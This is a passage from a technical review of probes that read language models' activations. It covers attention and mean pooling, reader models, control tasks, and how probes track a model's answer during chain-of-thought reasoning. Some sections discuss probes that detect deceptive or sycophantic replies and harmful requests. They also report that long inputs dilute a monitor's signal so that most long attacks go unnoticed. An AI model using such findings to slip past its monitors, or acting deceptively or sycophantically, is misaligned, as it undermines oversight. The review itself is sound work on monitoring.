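The weights sum to one, so *b* − *t* can move inside the sum, where it joins each token's value. All the weights have the same positive denominator, and multiplying both sides by it doesn't change which side is larger. The condition becomes

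sum over all tokens of exp(*q*·*x*ⱼ)(*v*·*x*ⱼ + *b* − *t*) > 0

Each token adds a positive or negative amount to the total, and that amount depends only on the token's own activation. The probe outputs "yes" if the total is positive.

One strong term can decide the result. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its classification when they removed the word "emergency". But the sum can also combine evidence from several sentences. In the desert example, suppose the probe gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the three sentences that reject an option, and each sentence has a value of −1 for the option it rejects. The Sahara then scores 0 and the others score −1/3, so the probe picks the Sahara. One head can therefore reach an answer by elimination, even if no activation contains that answer.

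A sum can't compute an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two facts is true. Suppose the model records each fact at its own token, and nothing else in the text depends on either of them. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the contributions of those two tokens, and *c* the contribution of all the others. The probe needs these two totals to be positive:

*g*₁(true) + *g*₂(false) + *c*  and  *g*₁(false) + *g*₂(true) + *c*

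It needs these two to be zero or negative:

*g*₁(true) + *g*₂(true) + *c*  and  *g*₁(false) + *g*₂(false) + *c*

The first pair sums to the same number as the second pair. That number can't be both positive and not positive, so no choice of *q*, *v*, *b* and *t* will work. This limit doesn't apply if the model has already combined the facts and stored the result at a later token, because the probe can read it there.

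A second head removes the restriction. Suppose each of the two tokens has the value +1 if its fact is true and −1 if it is false, ignoring the other tokens. One head puts most of its weight on true facts and adds the resulting value. The other puts most of its weight on false facts and subtracts the resulting value. When the facts differ, the first head contributes about +1 and the second contributes about −(−1), for a total of about 2. When they are the same, the contributions cancel and the total is 0. In general, the two heads have different denominators, and multiplying both out leaves a sum over pairs of tokens instead of single tokens.

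The small neural network in Kramár and colleagues' version transforms each activation separately before the attention step, so it doesn't combine evidence from different tokens. With one head, every term in the sum still comes from one token. The network does help when both facts are present in the same activation, or when the model encodes something in a form that no single direction captures. A neural network placed after the pooling could combine evidence from different tokens, if the facts could still be told apart in the average.

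### Long inputs dilute the signal

The denominator of the softmax grows with every token. In the worked example, the informative token has a weight of 0.92 in a text of 260 tokens. In a text of 30,000 tokens, the limit that Boppana and colleagues set for DeepSeek-R1's responses, the same *q* gives it a weight of 0.09. At 900,000 tokens, the weight is 0.003. Raising the first entry of *q* from 8 to about 16 would restore the original weight at that length, but a probe trained only on short texts can fit them without learning such a large value.

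McKenzie and colleagues saw something similar within a single sentence. A request for instructions on how to harass people could score lower if it came after a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

Kramár and colleagues measured the effect at the largest scale so far. They trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on long ones, made by adding whole code repositories to a short request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request for help with an attack came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

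They designed two alternatives to softmax pooling. MultiMax takes the highest value that each head finds anywhere in the text and adds these up:

*f* = sum over heads of the maximum over tokens of *v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ

where *y*ⱼ is the activation after the small neural network. In the worked example, a single MultiMax head with *v* = (2, 1) would score 3 if *s* is +1 and 1 if *s* is −1, however many zero activations surround the informative token. The other design, a maximum of rolling means, slides a window of ten tokens along the text, computes an attention-weighted average within each window and keeps the highest. The softmax then has to pick one token out of ten, not one out of 900,000.

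| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention with maximum of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Trained as above, tested with MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| MultiMax in training and testing | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The ordinary attention probe missed only 9.98% of attacks in short prompts, so it failed on long ones because of their length. It hardly ever triggered on long inputs, which dilution explains well, although the paper says at one point that softmax weighting makes it trigger too often on them. The last row also suggests that softmax pooling can handle long inputs if the training data includes them, but training then takes far more compute.

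The researchers also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Both designs they selected for further testing used something like MultiMax, which is independent support for the idea.

Taking a maximum can cause false alarms on long prompts, because every extra token is another chance for a high value. A probe trained with softmax pooling and switched to MultiMax only for testing caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 43.97% of the long harmless prompts. Even the version trained with MultiMax had a higher overall error than the ordinary attention probe, 5.35% against 3.53%, because the researchers counted false alarms on ordinary traffic much more heavily than missed attacks. The rolling version had the best balance of the new hand-designed probes, with an overall error of about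 2.5% or 2.6%, depending on how the researchers pooled the windows at test time.

The remedies are better suited to detecting harmful requests than to tracking a changing belief. A request for help with an attack remains harmful whatever surrounds it. A model's preferred answer can move from B to A and back, but the highest value so far can never fall as the text gets longer. With one MultiMax score per option, A could overtake B, and B could regain the lead only by exceeding its own earlier peak. The maximum of rolling means has the same defect. To follow a belief through a very long chain of thought, an experimenter could read the latest window instead of the highest-scoring one, or train an ordinary attention probe on prefixes as long as those in the test.

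### Reader models

All of these probes average or compare the tokens only once. A 2025 proposal would read chains of thought with a fine-tuned copy of the whole language model, which can do much more computation on the tokens. Two lines of published work show how such a reader model works.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, use a copy of the model they want to read, which they call the decoder. They run the original model on a text, take the activations from layer 15, and insert them into the decoder at layer 0, where the starting vectors of tokens would normally go. They add a question in plain English, and the decoder writes an answer in English. Inserting the activations at layer 0 lets all of the decoder's layers process them.

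The copy needs training because its lowest layers normally receive word vectors, which look quite different from activations from the middle of the model. *Patchscopes*-style methods, which insert activations into a model without training it for the task, have this mismatch, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research.

The training data come from texts where the experimenter knows what the activations should contain. Pan and colleagues put an instruction, such as "reply like a pirate", before an ordinary message. Because the model attends to the instruction as it processes the message, the message's activations contain information about the instruction. Another language model writes questions and answers about the instruction, such as what kind of character the model will play. The decoder receives the message's activations and is trained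 to answer the questions correctly, so it has to learn to recognise the information about the instruction. The researchers compare this to training a model to answer questions about images, with activations in place of the images.

An attention probe trained to predict options A to D can only return four probabilities, whereas a reader model can answer different questions about the same activations. Given the activations from the desert example, it could be asked which option the model favours, and then whether the model thinks the user is a child. Its answers may be unreliable on questions unlike those in its training data, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists among the method's main limitations.

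Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to address that limitation. They point out that earlier readers had a narrow purpose, such as describing what a model believes about its user, and that researchers had tested them on tasks close to their training. They trained a reader model, called an activation oracle, on much more varied tasks and tested it on tasks very different from those. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which combines the *LatentQA* conversations, a collection of yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task that needs no labels, in which the reader receives activations from web text and predicts the words before or after them. The paper proposes several changes, including better conversations and activations from several layers and positions at once.

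Reader models can compute far more than a small attention probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, a one-head probe with a yes-or-no label has 8,193 parameters (4,096 each for *q* and *v*, and one for *b*), while a reader that is a copy of the model has about 8 billion. More importantly, the copy has many layers of attention, and each layer can use the results of the one below. It could find two facts at different tokens, compute their exclusive-or, and use the result to direct attention in later layers. The copy also has the original model's knowledge, so if the activations show that the question is about the largest desert on Earth, it may be able to infer that polar deserts count, whether or not the original model did.

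That capacity makes a correct answer harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that a reader can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text alone. It would then perform as well as a reader that had found the answer in the activation itself.

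## Which probe recovers more, and when

Boppana and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two kinds of probe on chains of thought. They gave DeepSeek-R1 5,280 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, excluding those with known errors. They stored activations from every layer at every response token, then trained probes to predict the model's final choice among the four options. On 528 held-out questions, the attention probe was right 87.98% of the time, averaged over all positions. The single-token linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, and chance was about 28%.

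The 56-percentage-point difference is large, but it doesn't show how much a linear probe could recover from the same activations, because the linear probe in this experiment used settings chosen for another probe and had to work at every position in the text.

### How fair the comparison was

The researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for the attention probe, then trained the linear probe with the combination that worked best. They report no separate search for the linear probe. They also chose the attention probe's settings and layer by test accuracy, which tends to inflate its score. The inflation is probably small, because the second-best settings gave 86.13%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.24% at its best layer.

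Reusing the settings may have hurt the linear probe more. EleutherAI trained its attention probes with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the weights in small steps. Its mean-pooled and last-token probes did better with L-BFGS, which suits problems with a single best solution. Boppana and colleagues give a learning rate and a number of passes through the data for their linear probe, so they probably trained it in small steps too. Still, a better optimiser is unlikely to close a 56-point gap.

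The choice of token positions is a bigger concern. The linear probe had to predict the answer from a single token anywhere in the text, which could be a comma or part of a restated question or unfinished calculation. Its accuracy rose only slightly above chance, in the second half of the layers and towards the end of the text. A linear probe on Gemma 3 27B reached 86% in the last ten tokens, and the difference in training positions could explain the gap. The Gemma probe was trained only on the last 100 tokens, so a tenth of its training data came from the stretch where it did best. A DeepSeek-R1 response can run to 30,000 tokens, and the last ten would hardly affect the weights of a probe trained on all of them.

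The comparison also lacks a mean-pooled probe, so it can't separate the benefit of reading more tokens from the benefit of learning which ones to read. The only baselines were the single-token linear probe and the attention probe with random labels.

There was also no linear probe at a fixed position, such as the last token of the question. An experimenter could train one and use its prediction for the whole chain of thought. This might work well on MMLU, because the attention probe was confident throughout 41% of the responses. If the last token of the question also contained the answer in those cases, the fixed-position probe would easily beat 31.85%. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* shows that such a probe can succeed in smaller models, although mostly on yes-or-no questions that need little reasoning.

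There is good evidence that a single linear probe, at least when trained this way, can't recover DeepSeek-R1's final answer from an arbitrary token. It is still unclear whether recovering the answer requires learned attention.

### Why Gemma 3 27B looked different

Linear probes gave fairly similar results on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B, staying close to chance for most of the text. In *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, the linear probes on Gemma 3 27B could read the answer only in the last 40 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 seems to settle on its answer much earlier than Gemma 3 27B only when attention probe results for DeepSeek-R1 are compared with linear probe results for Gemma 3 27B. The studies also differ in their questions, labels and sample sizes.

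The Gemma probes predicted the correct answer rather than the model's own answer. This can't explain much of their low accuracy, which was near 50% for most of the text, because the two answers were the same on 86% of the questions.

Model size probably isn't the main reason either. Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on four smaller models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Accuracy on MMLU, averaged over positions, rose from 55.38% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73.41% for the 32-billion-parameter model. So an attention probe can read the answer at most positions in a model about as large as Gemma 3 27B. But unlike Gemma, these models were specially trained for long reasoning.

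The difficulty of the questions may matter more. When Boppana and colleagues applied their DeepSeek-R1 probe to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell to 67.77%. Moving the probe to a new dataset could explain some of that drop, but they also found that the answer became readable more gradually on these questions. The questions given to Gemma were also harder than MMLU's, so Gemma may have needed more of its reasoning to reach an answer.

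Single-token probes at the end of the prompt worked well for spotting anachronisms, but they can fail completely on another task. When Han and colleagues tried one on their synthetic task, it identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, against a baseline of 18.0%. Each problem presents every candidate once, in the same role and in a random position, so surface features don't reveal the answer.

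The Gemma probes were also trained on fewer questions, about 330 at a time, while Boppana and colleagues had about 4,750 left for training. Training an attention probe on Gemma's stored activations, with Gemma's own answers as labels, would show how much of the conflict comes from the type of probe. Fitting a linear probe to only the last 100 tokens on DeepSeek-R1 would allow the same comparison on that model.

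### When the label describes the whole text

Researchers have compared pooling methods more thoroughly on properties of a whole text, such as whether a reply is deceptive. For these properties, simple pooling often does as well as learned attention.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations using texts written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The attention, softmax and mean-pooled probes did best. The attention probe had the highest average AUROC on the development data, at more than 0.95, and the softmax probe was slightly ahead on the test data, but neither did much better than the mean-pooled probe. The last-token probe consistently did badly.

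The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on context from the whole conversation. A last-token probe can use that context only if the model has gathered it at the final token. Maximum pooling nearly matched the best methods on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few specific words revealed the stakes.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared five probes on three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the probes combined a method of fitting a direction (mass-mean or logistic regression) with a method of pooling (last-token or mean), and the fifth was a one-head attention probe. They chose one layer for each behaviour and restricted the probes to the part of the text where the behaviour should appear.

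The training examples for deception came from 306 true facts. The model received an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by the beginning of a fact. The probes read only the unfinished fact, which was worded identically in both classes, so they could detect the instruction only from the activations. The tests used two other datasets. In AI Liar, the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the scenario. In Roleplaying, a character with a reason to lie answers either honestly or deceptively.

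The high-stakes probes were trained on 3,000 of McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic examples. Bajwa and Poesio tested them on 2,984 real conversations from Anthropic's collection, one of the six collections McKenzie and colleagues had used.

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false claim. In each example, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief and asks for the assistant's view. The probes read only the assistant's reply. They were trained on examples about cities, translations, companies and general facts, then tested on examples about arithmetic. In 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples, the user was right and the assistant agreed, so a probe that detected only agreement would misclassify those examples.

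The AUROCs on the new datasets were:

| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | **0.879** |
| Mass-mean, mean pooling | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic, mean pooling | **0.722** | **0.774** | 0.825 |
| Attention | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

The ranking of the probes reverses on sycophancy because of how the examples were built. The replies share a short template and usually differ only in the last content word, which either repeats the user's claim or corrects it. Mean pooling averages that word with the rest of the template, which weakens its signal. The attention probe can learn to give that word more weight, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the repeated answer.

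The attention probe came second on high stakes and sycophancy and third on deception. Its average AUROC over the three was 0.767, slightly below the 0.774 of the logistic probe with mean pooling. But Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers using a mass-mean probe with mean pooling, which may have favoured mean pooling overall.

The deception scores depend more on the test set than on the pooling. Every probe except the last-token logistic one scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, but none scored above 0.706 on Roleplaying. The fitting method also mattered. With last-token pooling, replacing logistic regression with the mass-mean direction raised the combined score from 0.571 to 0.696. The training text stopped mid-sentence, while the test answers were complete, so the last token had a different role in training and testing. The logistic probe may have scored lower because it relied more on details specific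 to the unfinished facts.

Both McKenzie and colleagues and Bajwa and Poesio found that the last token is a poor choice for detecting high stakes, but Bajwa and Poesio's overall scores are much lower. Their attention probe scored 0.755, compared with about 0.96 for McKenzie and colleagues' probe on the Anthropic conversations in a model with 70 billion parameters. Bajwa and Poesio suggest model size as the reason, but they also cite McKenzie and colleagues' scores of 0.887 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 for one with 70 billion. Although those scores aren't specific to the Anthropic conversations, they suggest that size accounts for only a small part of the gap. The smaller training set or other differences in the set-up may also have mattered. Mean pooling's lead of 0.019 over attention might therefore disappear in a better-performing system.

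The ranking also depends on the measure. When the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the attention probe catches 7.3% of the high-stakes ones and the mean-pooled logistic probe catches 5.1%. Both rates are very low, and their order is the reverse of the AUROC ranking. On sycophancy, the last-token advantage is much larger at the same false-alarm rate than it is by AUROC, with the mass-mean probe catching 20.0% and the attention probe 5.0%. Bajwa and Poesio didn't check whether their probes confuse sycophancy with honest agreement, so even the best score may partly reflect honest agreement.

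### What the text ends on

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found an even clearer advantage for the last token. They built a mass-mean probe for violations of written rules in 20 areas, such as data protection and finance. Each example contained a rule and a scenario, and the researchers removed the field that gave the official outcome. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the average AUROC was:

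| Pooling | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over response tokens | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

Most of the loss from mean pooling came from averaging over the wrong tokens, since restricting the average to the response recovered about four fifths of the difference. For their high-stakes probes, Bajwa and Poesio similarly excluded formatting tokens that were identical in every example, because these made up 53% of the tokens in a training text and diluted the average. A comparison of mean pooling with another method is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which tokens they averaged.

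These AUROCs look less impressive beside two simple baselines. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.896, so the choice of pooling decided whether the probe beat it. Sadhu and colleagues also put random directions through the same procedure, including picking the best of 17 layers on validation data. The random directions averaged an AUROC of 0.71, because choosing a layer with labelled data gave them some of the signal. In 9 of the 20 areas, mean pooling over all tokens did not clearly beat its random baseline.

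The last-token probe was also sensitive to how the text ended. Its AUROC fell to 0.668 when the text ended with the rule instead of the scenario. Adding one sentence in a compliant tone to the end reversed its verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had caught, while a sentence with the opposite verdict at the beginning had almost no effect. Mean pooling would presumably be less sensitive to one added sentence, which would be only a small part of the average. Experimenters who control the format can make the text end in the right place, but someone monitoring ordinary conversations can't rely on it ending there.

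EleutherAI's experiments suggest that whether mean pooling or the last token works better depends on the dataset. Mean pooling usually worked better on the group of datasets EleutherAI calls MOSAIC, which covers tasks such as sorting news by topic, bank queries by purpose, and prompts by whether they try to bypass a model's safeguards. The last token usually worked better on datasets from an earlier project called Neurons in a Haystack.

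The attention probes mostly matched whichever simple method was better. On MOSAIC, an eight-head probe beat mean pooling on most datasets, while a one-head probe had mixed results. On the Haystack datasets, even a one-head probe beat mean pooling, but an eight-head probe showed no clear gain over the last-token probe. An attention probe can in principle reproduce the last-token probe, but it has to learn this from the training data, and its results on these datasets were noisy.

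The comparisons together look like this, with differences in AUROC unless the table gives another measure:

| Study | Model | Target | Best pooling | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Model's final answer | Attention | 56 points of accuracy over a single token; mean not tested |
| EleutherAI, MOSAIC | Two Gemma models | Topics, intents and similar | Eight-head attention, mostly | Shown only in plots |
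| EleutherAI, Haystack | Two Gemma models | Various text properties | Last token or attention | No clear difference |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | High stakes | Attention or softmax | Small over mean |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Deception | Mean | 0.026 over last token, 0.037 over attention |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | High stakes | Mean | 0.019 over attention, 0.087 over last token |
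| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | Last token | 0.018 over attention, 0.054 over mean |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Rule violations | Last token | 0.020 over response mean, 0.099 over full mean; attention not tested |

### How many tokens contain the evidence

Most of these results fit a simple rule: the best pooling depends on where the evidence lies in the text. A small calculation shows roughly where the balance tips. Suppose a text has *n* tokens and a linear probe gives a score at each one. Every score contains independent noise with standard deviation σ, and *k* of the scores also contain a signal of size *s*. The ratio of signal to noise is then:

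- for the last token, *s*/σ if it is one of the *k* tokens and 0 otherwise
- for the mean, (*ks*/*n*) / (σ/√*n*) = (*k*/√*n*)(*s*/σ)
- for attention spread evenly over exactly the *k* tokens, √*k* (*s*/σ)

The mean works better than an informative last token when *k*, the number of informative tokens, is larger than √*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens the probe reads. In the sycophancy data, *n* is about 12 per reply, so the mean would need about four informative tokens. Only a word or so differs between the classes, so the last token should work better. The high-stakes training texts had a median of 58 tokens for the probe to read, so the mean needs at least eight informative tokens, which seems plausible if the whole situation determines the stakes. In the deception data, the instruction to deceive could affect all six or so tokens of the unfinished fact, which again favours the mean.

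Noise in real activations isn't independent, because neighbouring tokens share much of their context. Averaging therefore removes less noise than the formula assumes, and the mean needs more informative tokens to outperform a single token. The last token may also contain a summary of the whole text if the model has gathered the evidence there through attention. That could explain the compliance results, where the evidence is spread across the scenario but the probe does best at the end of it.

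An attention probe that found exactly the informative tokens would never do worse than a single-token probe or a mean probe, because √*k* is at least 1 and at least *k*/√*n*. Its advantage over the mean probe is a factor of √(*n*/*k*), which falls to 1 when every token is informative (*k* = *n*). This may be why McKenzie and colleagues found so little difference between attention and mean probes.

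The attention probe has to learn which tokens to use from its training data, and what it learns may not work on new texts. On examples like those in its training data, Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe was the best of the five at detecting high stakes, with an AUROC of 0.996 against 0.993 for the mean-pooled logistic probe. It fell behind only on the real conversations.

Learned attention should help most on long chains of thought. Suppose a chain has 2,500 tokens, and 50 of them, scattered throughout, contain the answer. A probe on a random token has a 2% chance of reading one of those 50. With *k* informative tokens out of *n*, *k*/√*n* is 1, so a probe on the mean of all the tokens does as well as a probe that always reads a single informative token. Ideal attention does about seven times better. With only five informative tokens, the mean does 0.1 times as well as that single-token probe,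 and ideal attention does 2.2 times as well.

A mean-pooled probe on DeepSeek-R1's activations would check whether the comparison is fair and help show how widely the model's answer is spread across tokens. If the probe scored well, the model probably repeats its answer at many tokens. If it scored near chance, the answer is more likely to be at a few tokens that the attention probe has learned to find. The test would work best on questions where the model doesn't switch answers, because a mean gives earlier tokens as much weight as later ones. If the model favours B for 2,000 tokens and then switches to A, the mean may still favour B long after the switch.

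## Does the probe read a belief or work out the answer itself?

An attention probe predicts DeepSeek-R1's final answer far better than a single-token probe, but some of that advantage could come from the attention probe's own computation. Activations contain a lot of information about the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations contain all the information in the text, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

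The more a probe can compute, the less its success reveals about the model being probed. A reader model, for example, could reconstruct the question and answer it from its own knowledge. But a probe that can only compute a weighted sum of one activation's values needs the answer to be nearly explicit in that activation.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang found a way to measure part of this problem. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" gets tag 7, the right answer for "dog" is 7 in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

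The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network's 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the same network scores 92.8% on tags that ELMo couldn't represent. The low selectivity shows that the network could have memorised the real tags too, not that it did. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of its capacity to memorise but barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags, so the real task didn't need that capacity.

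The linear probe was the most selective, but it still memorised enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right. Kudo and colleagues' single-token probes learned to associate "2 + 3" with 5, probably through similar memorisation.

### Random labels

In a control that looks similar, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical attention probe on random answer letters. It scored 28.24% at its best layer, compared with 87.98% for the probe trained on the model's real answers. They concluded that their probes were "reading out information rather than performing separate extra computation".

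The attention probe's high accuracy on real answers and near-chance accuracy on random letters don't show that it reads a belief rather than working out the answer itself. A system that could solve every MMLU question by itself would produce the same results. It would score very well when trained on real answers, and near chance when trained on random letters and tested on new questions with random letters, because random letters give it nothing to learn.

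Hewitt and Liang's control assigns random tags to words, and the same words reappear in the test sentences, so a probe with enough capacity can do well by memorizing the tags. If random letters are assigned to individual questions instead, no probe, however powerful, can learn anything that helps it on new questions.

The random-label result does help rule out a leak between the training and test data, which could have let the probe answer from memorised question-letter pairs. The probe's accuracy on its training questions would also be useful, since it would show how many arbitrary pairs the probe can store. But memorisation is not the main concern, because the test questions are new.

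To test whether a probe works out answers itself, a control needs a label that the probe could work out from the activations but the model has little reason to. For example, an experimenter could put two unrelated statements before each question and label the example by whether exactly one of them is true. A one-head attention probe can't combine two facts in this way if they are at separate tokens, but a reader model probably could. A high score on this label would measure how much the probe can work out by itself.

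### Where in the model the answer appears

Comparing layers provides better evidence. Attention probes fail on DeepSeek-R1's early layers and succeed on layers 20 to 60, with a sharp shift in between. The words of the question should be easiest to recover from the early layers. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest this is true of ELMo, since probes on its first layer seemed to rely more on the identity of each word than probes on its second. If the attention probe were working out the answers from the words, it should also have succeeded at an early layer such as layer 5. Its failure there suggests that it depends on something DeepSeek-R1 has computed by layer 20.

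That something could still fall short of an answer. Suppose the model registers how well each option fits the question as it reads the options, with values of 1 for A, 3 for B, 0 for C and 1 for D, but hasn't yet compared them. If the probe's query vector picks up these values, the softmax gives B's token a weight of

e³ / (e¹ + e³ + e⁰ + e¹) = 0.76

and the probe predicts B. The comparison between the options happened inside the probe. The model may well make the same comparison later, but the probe's success doesn't show that it already has. A single-token probe can't make this comparison unless the model has brought all four values together at one token.

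Training problems could also explain the failures at early layers. Activations usually grow as each layer adds to the residual stream, so a probe may learn more slowly from the small activations of the early layers. Boppana and colleagues normalised the activations of GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's larger open reasoning model, but mention no such step for DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS, probes on the first few layers could partly predict the answer.

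This partial success might mean that, for some questions, the probe needs little more than the words. It might also come from late positions, where the model has nearly written its answer, because GPT-OSS's shorter responses give those positions more weight in the average. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers also used it on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, where the probe worked only in the second half of the layers. But unstable training may explain the patchy failures in the 14-billion-parameter model, and a similar pattern appeared in the 32-billion-parameter one. The sharp shift at layer 20 would be more convincing if it still appeared with normalisation and from several random starting points.

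### Controls that could tell the difference

A better control keeps the labels the same and takes away some or all of the model's own work on the question. Several are possible:

| Control | Result that would count against the probe |
|---|---|
| Same probe on token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer | It does as well, so the words are enough |
| Same probe on a randomly initialised model | It does as well, so the probe needs nothing that the model learned in training |
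| Same probe on a weaker model that reads the same text | It does as well, so the probe needs nothing specific to the original model |
| Same probe on the question's activations alone | It does as well, so the readings during the reasoning need not reflect the reasoning |
| Text classifier given the same prefix | It does as well, so the activations add nothing to the text |

The experimenter should compare the scores at each point in the chain of thought. Near the end, the model writes its answer, so any control with access to the text should succeed.

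If a probe scores no better on the model than on one of these controls, it may be working out the answer itself, but the similar scores may not prove this. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe on an untrained network scored 96.3% on parts of speech, close to the 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. The probe on the untrained network apparently relied more on memorised words, so the similar scores had different causes.

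The embedding control is nearly useless for a single-token linear probe at a fixed position. The embedding of a question mark is the same whatever the question, so it can't contain the answer. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), linear probes read the last token of the prompt to distinguish coherent from incoherent philosophical statements. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.50 on the embeddings and 0.79 at layer 18. If all the prompts ended with the same token, the probe on the embeddings could only have scored 0.50.

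The study's text classifiers are more informative. One used single words and word pairs and scored 0.49. Another used short character strings and scored 0.52, so the wording carried almost no information about the label. All versions of each statement also stayed in the same fold.

Researchers can test a linear probe more strictly when theory predicts how much it should outperform a control. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes a test with 40 hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and produce a visible symbol at each step. A "belief state" here is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the unseen states, given the symbols so far. Linear probes could recover these probabilities from language models' activations, but those models might have represented only next-symbol probabilities.

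The probes' advantage over that alternative followed the theoretical prediction across the 40 processes. In one process, Mess3, the two sets of probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe should have no advantage, and it had none. No such theory exists for the answers to exam questions, so experimenters must rely on rougher controls.

A probe that predicts the correct answer may be working it out itself instead of reading the model's belief. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with the direct answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, the probe on GPT-J was 71.0% accurate and the model itself 50.4%. But the probe had been trained on many labelled examples and the model had been given none, so the gap does not by itself show that the model's beliefs were more accurate than its answers.

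When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its direct answers outperformed the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and by 4.0 points on CREAK. The probe still did better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 1.7 points. In most disagreements between probe and model, at least one of them was uncertain. Only CREAK had many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong.

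The embedding control is a meaningful test for small attention probes. An attention probe on the embeddings of a whole prefix is a word-counting classifier with learned weights, so it could pick up on how often the reasoning names each option. Boppana and colleagues' baselines include neither this control nor an untrained or weaker model.

The chain-of-thought monitor is a second language model that reads only the written reasoning. It was instructed not to solve the question and to return "N/A" if the reasoning didn't yet lean towards an option, so it measures how much the reasoning reveals about the model's answer. Without those instructions, a capable monitor could answer most MMLU questions itself and match DeepSeek-R1 simply because both were right. Either way, the monitor isn't a substitute for a text classifier, which should be about as powerful as the probe for a fair comparison.

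Some of Boppana and colleagues' other results suggest that the probe isn't relying on knowledge stored in its own weights. It worked fairly well on GPQA-Diamond without retraining, and a few vectors of weights can't have learned graduate-level science from MMLU. But its GPQA-Diamond score is an average that includes late positions where the text already reveals the answer.

Forced answering gives some evidence about whether the probe works out the answer itself at early positions. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU, the forced answer was correct more often than the probe when the two disagreed, so the probe was no more accurate overall than the model was when it had to answer at once. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, the probe was correct more often when they disagreed, so the same argument doesn't work there.

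A reader model that receives the embeddings of every token is a language model reading the text, and it can work out the answer itself. It would do well on both the embedding control and the text control, so its correct answers provide very little evidence about the model it reads.

Cases are informative only when the activations contain something missing from the text that the control receives. Pan and colleagues' training data provide such cases, because a copy of the model given only the message's text has no access to the instruction that came before it.

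An experimenter could do the same for final answers by hinting at a wrong option in the prompt and hiding the hint from the reader and a text-only copy. If the reader predicted the model's wrong answers better than the copy did, the extra information must have come from the activations. This would work only if the written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

### What more a belief requires

A probe that passed all of these tests would show that the model had computed information about the answer and that its activations contain this information. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a representation must meet further criteria before it is useful to think of it as a belief. They propose four (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) and treat each as a matter of degree.

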